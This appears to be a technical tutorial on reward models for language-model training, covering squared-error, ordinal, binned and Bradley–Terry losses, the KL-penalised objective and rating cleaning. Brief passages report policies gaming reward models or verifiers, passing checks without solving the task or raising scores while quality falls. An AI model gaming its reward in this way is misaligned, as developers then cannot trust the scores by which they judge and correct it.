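# Reward models for language models: fitting a score to human judgments, and whether one number can represent human preferences

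## What a reward model does in training a language model

A reward model is a language model altered to output a number instead of text. It takes a prompt (the user's message and any earlier conversation) and one response to it, and outputs a score meant to predict how raters, usually paid annotators, would judge the response. Developers use the score mainly to train a second language model, the one that will talk to users. This second model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for them.

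Turning a language model into a reward model takes only a small change. A language model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and uses it to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Engineers replace this last step with a reward head, a small layer, usually linear, that turns the vector into a single score. They then adjust the network until its scores match human judgments. The network can be almost any size. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model built at Meta from a model with 70 billion parameters. The one in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) has 0.6 billion, and training it took at most half an hour on one graphics chip.

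### Why people cannot do the scoring themselves

After its first training on web text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows a large model of this kind completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with fragments of unrelated web pages. A program could check the name, but there is no formula for most of what separates a good reply from a poor one, such as tact or the right amount of detail. People can recognise these qualities, so human judgment is the natural source of reward.

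Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response that the policy writes during training, which is too many for people to rate themselves. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model from the chip maker NVIDIA whose main reinforcement learning stage ran for 120 steps of 8,192 responses each, or about 980,000 responses in total. At one minute per response, a rater would need about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. A large staff could not rate the responses in advance either, because the policy changes after every step and only then writes the next batch. The harm-recovery project, by contrast, had 1,130 human preference examples. A reward model uses thousands of human judgments to score millions of responses, so the training depends on how well the model generalizes from those judgments.

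### The training loop

Developers usually start with a model they have already trained to answer questions by imitating example answers. They then run a four-step loop. Meta's system, which produces chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, illustrates each step.

The first step is to sample responses. A policy draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Nie and colleagues took their prompts from real conversations, removed near-duplicates, and limited each character to 3 percent of the sample.

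Next, raters judge the responses. Meta's annotators saw the character's description, the conversation so far and two candidate responses, and ranked the two by how engaging they were. The team then filtered the pairs on features such as differences in length and number of emojis. Otherwise, the reward model might have learned to favor long replies or ones with many emojis, features that can correlate with quality without causing it.

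The third step is fitting the reward model, in which an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters until its scores agree with the judgments as closely as possible. Developers commonly hold back some judgments for testing. The harm-recovery project held back a tenth and kept the version of its model with the lowest error.

In the fourth step the reward model replaces the raters and the policy trains against it. Several of the 2026 systems use group relative policy optimisation, in which the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt and the algorithm compares their scores. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, gives the usual formula. The advantage of response *i* is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation:

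$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Four responses that score 1, 2, 2 and 3 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The algorithm makes the tokens of the last response more likely and those of the first less likely, and leaves the probabilities of the middle two roughly unchanged.

After enough of these updates, the policy writes responses unlike the ones that raters judged, and the scores become less reliable. Developers therefore repeat the process with new samples and judgments. Meta's team went through fifteen versions of its model, starting in January 2024.

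### The objective and its penalty

In symbols, the fourth step looks for the policy that does best on this objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- *x* is a prompt drawn from a collection *D*, and *y* is a response to it.
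- π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy, with adjustable parameters θ; π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that it writes *y* when given *x*.
- *r*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score. Its parameters φ stay fixed while the policy trains.
- 𝔼 stands for an average, here over prompts and over the policy's own responses.
- π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage began.
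- *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference. It equals the average, over the policy's responses, of log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) − log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*), and it is zero only when the two models agree completely.
- β is a number, zero or larger, that sets the price of drifting.

If the policy becomes ten times as likely as the reference to write a certain response, the penalty for that response is 0.23 points when β is 0.1, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. The change is worthwhile only if the response's score makes up for the penalty. This keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text covered by the reward model's training data. Without a restraint like this, training can raise the score while real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

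For a fixed prompt, the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

*Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference model with every response reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β. With β at 0.5, a response that scores one point above another has its relative probability multiplied by e², about 7. A lead of two points multiplies it by about 55. A reward model that ranks every response correctly can therefore still distort the policy if it gets the gaps between scores wrong.

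Developers differ in how much of the penalty they keep. Nie and colleagues keep it but use a running average of earlier checkpoints as the reference. The recipe in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a β of only 0.001 in the final stage. The GLM-5 team dropped the term from its reasoning training to speed up improvement, and the five runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also omitted it. In the two cases without the penalty, the reward came from verdicts on whether an answer was correct or met a written list of criteria. Such rewards probably leave less to exploit than a score fitted to preferences when a policy moves far from its starting point, which may be why the developers felt safe removing the penalty.

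### Ratings and comparisons

Raters give their judgments in two main forms. A rating is a number for one response, such as a helpfulness score from 0 to 4. A comparison states which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Ratings show how much better one response is than another (cardinal information), whereas comparisons show only which is better (ordinal information). For example, a rater who would score three responses 4, 3 and 0 and a rater who would score them 4, 1 and 0 would give the same answers when comparing them in pairs.

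The exponential in the last formula depends on cardinal information, meaning the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Ratings provide this directly if raters use the scale evenly, so that the step from 3 to 4 means as much as the step from 0 to 1. A single comparison gives only the order of two responses. A large set of comparisons can yield gap sizes, but only with an assumption about how often raters favour the weaker response. Developers usually fit ratings by squared error and comparisons by a pairwise loss.

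Some systems mix the two. The reward model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads two responses together, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both, and then gives each a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score.

### Origins

Before the method was used for chatbots, Christiano and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) used people's comparisons of short video clips to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, without giving the programs access to the game's score. Stiennon and colleagues (*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts, with a reward model fitted to comparisons and a KL penalty on the policy. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones. Ouyang and colleagues (*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, 2022) extended the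 method from one task to instructions in general. Raters preferred answers from their smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Lambert traces the standard three-stage recipe (imitation, reward model, reinforcement learning) to InstructGPT, and notes that ChatGPT then made the technique famous.

### What reward models do in 2026

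Reward models are mainly used to train a policy, but they have two other uses. One is best-of-*n* selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In the harm-recovery project, for example, a reward model scores candidate plans for undoing damage on a computer, and the agent follows the top one. This method requires generating *n* times as many responses, and each extra response helps less as *n* grows. After 16 samples, the next has only a 1 in 17 chance of outscoring the best so far. Selection also moves the output away from the original policy, by a KL divergence of at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 for *n* = 16. Training causes such drift too, but best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them.

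Reward models also filter training data. Nie and colleagues generate several responses to each user prompt, keep the highest-scoring one if it clears a fixed threshold, and add it to the examples that the next version of the model learns to imitate. Picking the best response only requires ranking responses to the same prompt, but applying a fixed threshold also requires a given score to mean the same thing across prompts, whether the response is a joke or a piece of advice. The team also uses scores to choose prompts, favouring those where the current model scores low or where its responses vary widely in score.

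Developers now use automatic checks alongside reward models. In mathematics and programming, software can often judge an answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests, and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* counts training on checkable or criteria-graded tasks as a standard stage. Where checks cover every task, developers may skip the reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without one because every prompt in the data had a programmatic test and a reward model would only have added noise. Like reward models, automatic checks can be exploited, and *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) warns that a model can satisfy the verifier without solving the task.

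Most general-purpose assistants need both verifiers and reward models. The recipe in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) covers 21 training environments, from code to safety, and ends with a separate stage for human preferences. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA's engineers send each response to either a verifier or a reward model. They also train several specialist models and merge them into one. The human-preference specialist accounted for 20 percent of the prompts in the first round of merging and 30 percent in the second, a rough measure of how much of the training still depends on human preferences.

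Reward models have changed in form, but they still give the training algorithm one number per response. Many developers now prefer a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes abandoning models with a plain scoring head. Instead, the policy itself grades responses against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, and this requires only a small set of human annotations. The GLM-5 team uses both kinds of reward model along with fixed rules. It found that models that simply return a score give steady signals efficiently but are easier for a policy to game, while generative ones are harder to game but give noisier verdicts. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that when a judge uses a rubric, its verdicts on the separate criteria are also combined into one scalar.

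That number can be wrong for two reasons. The reward model may fit the judgments badly, because it was trained on too few of them or because its loss function discarded something the raters expressed. More data or a better method can fix that. Or there may be no correct number. If half the raters want a short answer and half want a thorough one, or if one rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores agrees with all the judgments, however many the developers collect.

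## Fitting a reward head to ratings by squared error

When raters have scored individual responses, the obvious way to train a reward model is to make it predict those scores. For example, if raters gave a response a 3 for helpfulness, the model should give it a score close to 3. A model trained this way is called a regression reward model.

### The reward head

The network computes one vector per token, and in Meta's Llama 3 70B each vector has 8,192 entries. A linear reward head multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results:

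$$r = w^\top h + b$$

Here *h* is the vector at the last token of the response, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The head uses the last token's vector because the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole response.

A head can also output several numbers, one per attribute. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used five: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a scale from 0 to 4. On Llama 3 70B, such a head has about 41,000 weights, compared with 70 billion in the network that feeds it. Developers who need a single reward must decide how to weight the five outputs.

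### The starting model

The head starts untrained, so most of what a reward model can recognise in a response comes from the language model underneath. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) measured how much the choice of that language model matters. The study built reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher. At the end of 2024, half of the top 30 entries on the benchmark's leaderboard used a Llama 3 model from Meta. Among models of similar size, though, the best alternative beat the Llama model by 3 to 14 percent. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did so consistently, whether trained on ratings or on comparisons.

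All of these models are old, so the ranking is of little use today. The size of the effect matters more, because papers that propose a new loss function often report gains of a few percent, and a different starting model could produce a gain that large with the same loss.

The starting model's earlier training matters too. Ahrabian and colleagues got a RewardBench score of 72.9 from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on web text, and 84.2 from a version that had also learned to imitate example answers. Most of the gain came from hard chat questions and safety. Further alignment training after that stage lowered the score by 3 to 5 percent. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, likewise got better results from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B than from either its untuned version or a 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA model.

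Trying every candidate takes a lot of compute, and ordinary benchmark scores are only a partial substitute. Ahrabian and colleagues found several benchmarks whose scores correlated with reward-model accuracy at 0.8 or more, but the top few models on any one benchmark were often not the best few starting points for a reward model. A formula combining two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the parameter count identified the best starting points more accurately than any single benchmark did.

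### The loss and its minimum

For *N* rated responses, where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the rating of response *y<sub>i</sub>* to prompt *x<sub>i</sub>*, the mean squared error is

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i) - s_i\big)^2$$

With several attributes, the loss averages the squared errors over all the outputs.

What does a network learn from this loss? Take one prompt and one response, and let *S* be the rating from a rater picked at random. Write μ for the average of *S* and *c* for the reward model's output. Adding and subtracting μ inside the square gives

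$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-S)^2\big] = (c-\mu)^2 + 2(c-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[\mu-S] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu-S)^2\big] = (c-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(S)$$

The middle term is zero because *S* equals μ on average. The variance does not depend on *c*, so the loss is smallest when *c* equals μ. The ideal output is therefore the average rating for that response to that prompt.

Suppose three raters rate a response 4, 3 and 2, and the model outputs 2.2. The squared errors are 3.24, 0.64 and 0.04, and their mean is 1.307. That mean equals the variance of the ratings around their average of 3, which is 0.667, plus the squared distance between the model's output and that average, which is 0.8², or 0.64.

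The gradient, which tells the optimiser how to change the output, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = 2(c-\mu) = 2(2.2-3) = -1.6$$

The gradient is negative, so raising the output lowers the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient is −1.6*h* for the head's weights, and the gradient passed to the network below is −1.6*w*. Once the output reaches 3, the gradient is zero, although the loss is still 0.667. So when the loss levels off well above zero, a developer needs an estimate of how much raters disagree to tell whether the model is poor or already as accurate as it can be.

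The same algebra shows that the loss on separate ratings and the loss on their average differ only by a constant, so their gradients are identical. The choice matters only when some responses have more raters than others, because separate ratings then give those responses more weight.

The proof assumes that the network can set each output freely. In practice, one set of weights produces all the scores and each response has only a handful of ratings, so the network has to estimate a response's average rating partly from ratings of similar responses. With too little data its estimates will be poor, but it is still being trained to predict the average.

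*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) also gives a statistical justification for squared error, which is that minimising it yields the maximum-likelihood parameters if ratings follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread. Ratings from 0 to 4 do not follow a normal distribution, but the proof above works for any distribution. The main limitation of squared error is that it recovers only the mean. A response gets a 2 if everyone scores it 2, but also if half the raters score it 0 and half score it 4. Telling these cases apart takes a model that also predicts the spread of ratings. The mean is also sensitive to mistakes. If four raters give a 4 and a fifth misreads the prompt and gives a 0, the average falls to 3.2. Minimising the absolute error instead would target the median (*DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, 2025), which here is still 4.

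### Scores for unfinished responses

The head can produce a number at any token, but standard training corrects only the last one, and the earlier outputs are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained the earlier outputs too. Nikulkov started with a reward model fitted to comparisons and added two squared-error terms to its loss. The first penalises the gap between the output at each token and the final score, and the second penalises jumps between neighbouring tokens. The first term pushes each output towards the average final score of responses that begin the same way, as proved above. Nikulkov blocked this term from changing the final score, so it moves only the earlier outputs.

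To test the result, Nikulkov had the models pick the better of two responses after reading half of each. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 60.1 to 88.9 percent accuracy, while its accuracy on complete responses stayed at about 93.5 percent. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained only about five points on half-responses. In one example, the response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct ones follow.

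Such a model can also save memory during reinforcement learning. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm, needs a critic to predict the final reward from a partial response, and the new outputs estimate the same thing. Using one network as both reward model and critic cut peak memory by 27 percent. Training at every token has a precedent in mathematics, where the "outcome reward models" Lambert describes are trained to predict at each token of a solution whether the final answer is correct.

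### Preparing the ratings

The quality of a regression reward model trained to predict average ratings depends on the individual ratings. In *HelpSteer2*, about 1,000 American annotators rated two responses to each prompt, one after the other, which made them more likely to give clearly different scores to clearly different responses. Three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three people's helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points.

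Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the samples whose remaining scores differed by more than 2 points, about a tenth of the total. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. In all, they and their contractor threw away about half of the annotations, which left 21,362 rated responses. They measured agreement on helpfulness with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.465 in the first batches to 0.706 with clearer guidelines and stricter checks, and to 0.791 after the final filter.

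Part of that rise is automatic, because removing disagreements leaves ratings that agree more. The filter can also change the rating that the reward head is trained to predict. If five people rate a response 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, their average is 2.4, but the three ratings that agree most average 4. Dropping the zeros corrects the label if they came from careless raters, but discards a real opinion if two of the five people found the response useless. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some disagreement reflects taste, and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise.

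Averaging several raters' scores is a milder way to reduce noise. If raters' errors are independent, the average of three ratings has a third of the error variance of a single rating. *Poolwise* (2026) puts the reliability of a single *HelpSteer2* rater, measured against the others, at 0.62 for helpfulness, which leaves plenty of noise to remove.

But averaging more ratings does not help when a strict rater judges some responses and a lenient one judges others. The usual correction is to standardise the ratings by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. If one rater gives three responses 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, both sets of ratings become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on machine translations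 that 16 students had rated from 1 to 5. Agreement between raters rose from 0.23 to 0.28, which is still low on a scale where 1 is perfect. Using a reward model fitted to the standardised ratings by squared error, they improved a translation system with only 800 rated translations.

Standardising each rater's scores works well when raters see a similar mix of responses. A rater who happens to get unusually good responses will have a high mean, and standardising will wrongly lower the scores of those responses. Standardising also discards the scale's written definitions, so a score of 0 means "typical for this rater" instead of "not helpful at all".

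Developers may also rescale ratings, for example by mapping 1 to 5 onto 0 to 1. This preserves the order of the responses and the relative size of the gaps between them, but it affects policy training, where the score is divided by the penalty strength β. Dividing every score by four without changing β makes the penalty effectively four times as strong. With several attributes, the one whose ratings vary most tends to dominate the loss unless the developer rescales them all.

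### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Squared error treats ratings as measurements on an evenly spaced scale. Predicting 2 for a response rated 1 gives the same error as predicting 5 for one rated 4. But raters see words or stars, and the step from "bad" to "mediocre" may not be as large as the step from "good" to "excellent".

Assuming that the steps between ratings are equal can change which response comes out ahead. Suppose response A gets a 2 and a 5, and response B gets two 3s. A has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. But suppose raters think of 3 as the point where an answer becomes usable, so that the step from 2 to 3 is worth three units and every other step is worth one. The five levels have the values 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, and B has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which concerns leaderboards of language models, calls this kind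 of reversal a modelling error that more data cannot fix.

When raters agree on each response, the fitted scores keep the responses in the right order, because a 4 is better than a 3 however much they differ in quality. The differences between scores can still misrepresent the differences in quality. This doesn't affect best-of-*n* selection, which uses only the order, but it distorts reinforcement learning under the KL penalty.

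A scale with few levels also hides real differences. Wang and colleagues found that in 45.5 percent of the *HelpSteer2* pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one response when they compared the two.

### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression uses the order of the levels without assuming that they are evenly spaced. It keeps a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*) and adds thresholds *b*<sub>1</sub> < *b*<sub>2</sub> < …, which training adjusts along with the network. A rating lands above level *k* when the hidden score plus some random noise exceeds *b<sub>k</sub>*. If the noise follows a logistic distribution,

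$$P(s>k\mid x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-b_k\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If raters use level 3 for a wide range of quality, *b*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub> end up far apart. McCullagh popularised the logistic version of this model in 1980 as the "proportional odds model", according to *Ordinal Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Recommendation* (2020).

A recent application to reward models, *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), used no paid raters. Instead, a language model judged how satisfied users were with a chatbot's reply, based on their next message in real conversations. Dropping unclear cases left about 186,000 replies, each labeled 1 for rejection, 2 for pointing out an error, 3 for positive engagement or 4 for explicit satisfaction. The order of these labels is plausible, but there is little reason to think the steps between them are equal.

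Their loss turns each label into three yes-or-no questions: is the label above 1, above 2, above 3? The reward model gives a probability for each, and the loss adds up the three cross-entropies (the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer):

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(s>k)\log P(s>k\mid x,y)+\mathbb{1}(s\le k)\log\big(1-P(s>k\mid x,y)\big)\Big]$$

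The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.92, 0.62 and 0.38, and the true label is 3. The correct answers are yes, yes and no. The model gave these answers probabilities of 0.92, 0.62 and 0.62, so the loss is about 1.04. A model that favours label 1 gets two answers wrong, while one that favours label 2 gets one wrong, so the loss depends on the order of the labels.

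To score a new response, the model adds up the probabilities:

$$R(x,y) = 1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(s>k\mid x,y)$$

In the example the score is 1 + 0.92 + 0.62 + 0.38 = 2.92. Peng and colleagues note that this sum is the expected value of the label. But an expected value counts every step as one unit, so computing the score this way brings back the equal spacing that the loss avoided. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the score would equal the average label, which is also the number that minimizes squared error. A developer who doubts that the steps are equal would have to use the hidden score *r* instead and accept the spacing implied by the logistic noise.

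The practical case for the method therefore depends on its performance with limited data and on the probabilities it supplies. Peng and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for a single pass through the data. The larger one scored 86.0 on RewardBench, below several rivals trained on comparisons, but 69.7 on a hard test of resistance to superficial style, where the best rival scored 62.8. Its score gaps also predicted well how often it was right. The confidence they implied was off by an average of 2.76 percentage points, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. However, the team did not train a squared-error model on the same labels, so these results do not isolate the effect of the ordinal loss.

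The labels may well have mattered more. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and a second check by a language model corrected 572 labels that reflected such complaints. Without that step, the smaller model's accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent.

Ordinal models can also correct for strict and lenient raters. The model in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* subtracts a severity term for each rater before applying the thresholds. In a reward model, this could replace standardising. It would not lower a rater's scores just because they happened to see good responses, if the raters' assignments overlap enough to separate severity from quality. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also uses thresholds for graded comparisons such as "slightly better".

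### Classification over score bins

Another alternative is for the head to output a probability for each of several score bins, much as a language model does for each possible next token. The reward is the average of the bin values, weighted by those probabilities. The simplest training target puts all the probability on the correct bin, but *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) points out that plain classification treats every wrong class alike, even though a 3 should count as closer to a 4 than to a 1.

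Farebrother and colleagues compared targets that keep some information about distance. They worked on value functions, which predict the total future reward in games and robotics, but the same construction applies to ratings. With bins at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and an average rating of 2.7, a "two-hot" target puts probability 0.3 on bin 2 and 0.7 on bin 3, the two nearest bins, so that its average is exactly 2.7. The "HL-Gauss" target centres a normal curve on 2.7 and gives each bin the area under the curve across that bin. With the standard deviation they recommend, three quarters of a bin's width, the five bins get about 0.00, 0.05, 0.34, 0.47 and 0.14. For both targets, training minimises the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and the target.

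Farebrother and colleagues reported improvements over squared error with HL-Gauss, including 30 percent on Atari games and 67 percent on robotic manipulation. They attributed the gains mainly to better handling of noisy targets and targets that change during training. Ratings are noisy but do not change during training, so only the explanation about noise applies to a reward model.

Two years later, *Start Classifying* (2026) ran a closer test, changing the loss of the PPO critic while a language model with 7 billion parameters learned mathematics. Average accuracy on five sets of competition problems was 15.9 percent with squared error, 14.9 with all the probability on one bin, 17.6 with two-hot and 18.7 with HL-Gauss. Classification alone slightly lowered accuracy, and the improvement came from targets that account for the distance between bins. Having more outputs may also help, since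 a single-output head can push the vector *h* only along *w*, whereas a head with many bins can combine many directions. But this cannot fully explain the gain, because the head trained with all the probability on one bin has just as many outputs.

A standard objection to bins is that the range of scores must be fixed in advance, but this matters less for ratings because a scale from 0 to 4 has a known range. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) notes that fixing the range is awkward when future rewards are unknown.

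Evidence from reward models and similar scorers is limited and mixed. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) finds that squared error works slightly better than two-class cross-entropy for a reward model that steers text as a language model writes it. For judging image quality, *Next Token Is Enough* (2025) finds that a model does better when it writes the score as text than when it uses a linear head trained by squared error, though longer training narrows the gap. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a reward model that outputs probabilities over discrete ratings beats earlier reward models by 2.9 to 7.4 percent. However, it was trained on comparisons, and many of the earlier models were built from different starting models, a difference that can account for a gap of that size.

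Squared error and probabilities over levels can also be combined. A language model that writes its rating as a digit already assigns a probability to every digit. The method in *REAL* (2026) computes the expected digit from these probabilities and trains the model to reduce the squared error between that number and the target rating. According to *TRACT* (2025), computing the expected digit only after ordinary cross-entropy training is not enough, because the model can still make large numerical errors.

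A fair test would train reward models with squared error, an ordinal loss and HL-Gauss on the same human ratings, from the same starting model, and then train a policy on each. None of these works ran that test. Until someone does, squared error is a sensible default for ratings like those in *HelpSteer2*, and a developer with limited time will probably gain more from cleaner labels or a better starting model than from a different loss.

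## Fitting a reward head to comparisons

Many preference datasets contain only comparisons, so they provide no target score for a squared-error loss. The reward head can stay the same, but the loss needs an assumption about how two scores lead to a choice.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual assumption in 1952. Their model gives each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. An item with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. Reward models use the same formula with each strength written as the exponential of a score:

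$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function from the ordinal model above. Two responses with equal scores are each predicted to win half the time. When the scores differ, the higher-scoring response is predicted to win 73 percent of the time for a gap of 1, 88 percent for a gap of 2 and 95 percent for a gap of 3.

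The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. In his model, each item makes a noisy impression on the judge, who picks the item with the stronger impression. If the noise is normal, the probability that A wins is Φ((*r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>*)/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *x*, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. If that difference follows a logistic distribution instead, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader probabilistic model.

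With *s* set to 1.7, the two models' predictions never differ by more than about one percentage point, but in relative terms they differ more for upsets. At a score gap of 6, the weaker response wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 5,000 under Thurstone. Few preference datasets could be used to distinguish the two models, and Bradley–Terry has simpler derivatives.

### The loss, with an example

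Maximum likelihood means choosing the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Let *y<sub>i</sub><sup>c</sup>* be the response that the rater chose in comparison *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub><sup>r</sup>* the one the rater rejected. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^c)-r_\phi(x_i,y_i^r)\big)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Changing the sign and averaging gives a loss to minimise:

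$$L(\phi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^c)-r_\phi(x_i,y_i^r)\big)$$

Lambert warns that maximising the average probability, without the logarithm, is a different objective. Raising one pair's probability from 0.01 to 0.11 would then count as much as raising another's from 0.5 to 0.6. With the logarithm, the first change reduces the pair's loss by 2.4 and the second by 0.18, so the loss puts much more weight on confident mistakes.

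Suppose the chosen response scores 2.2 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1.2, the predicted preference is σ(1.2) = 0.7685, or about 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.7685 = 0.263. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r^c}=\sigma(1.2)-1=-0.23,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r^r}=1-\sigma(1.2)=+0.23$$

An optimiser therefore raises the first score and lowers the second by equal amounts. As with squared error, the gradient is the prediction minus the observation, which here is a predicted probability of 0.77 minus an observed choice of 1.

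Adding 5 to both scores gives 7.2 and 6.0, but the gap is still 1.2, so the prediction, loss and gradients stay the same. The head's constant *b* cancels in the same way, so the loss never changes it. The added number, called the prompt offset, can differ from prompt to prompt, so the loss does not determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another.

The gradient for the head's weights is −0.23(*h<sup>c</sup>* − *h<sup>r</sup>*), where the two vectors are the network's representations of the responses. Its size depends on both the prediction error and the distance between the vectors. Two long answers that differ in one wrong digit may have almost identical vectors, so the pair barely changes the weights even if the model has ranked the answers wrongly. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) treats this dependence on distance as a bias of the loss and proposes a normalised loss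 called NormBT.

### When raters say how much better

Some raters give a strength along with their choice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The plain loss ignores this number. Three variants put it to use, where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's and *m* is the strength:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

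$$L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

In the last formula, *p* is the target probability that the developer assigns to each strength. *Beyond Binary Preferences* cites one published set of targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four levels, from strongest to weakest. If the rater in the example called the first response "much better", the losses are as follows.

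| Loss | Value at a gap of 1.2 | Gradient for the chosen score | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.263 | −0.23 | infinite |
| Margin, *m* = 3 | 1.95 | −0.86 | infinite |
| Scaled, *m* = 3 | 0.79 | −0.69 | infinite |
| Soft label, *p* = 0.95 | 0.32 | −0.18 | 2.94 |

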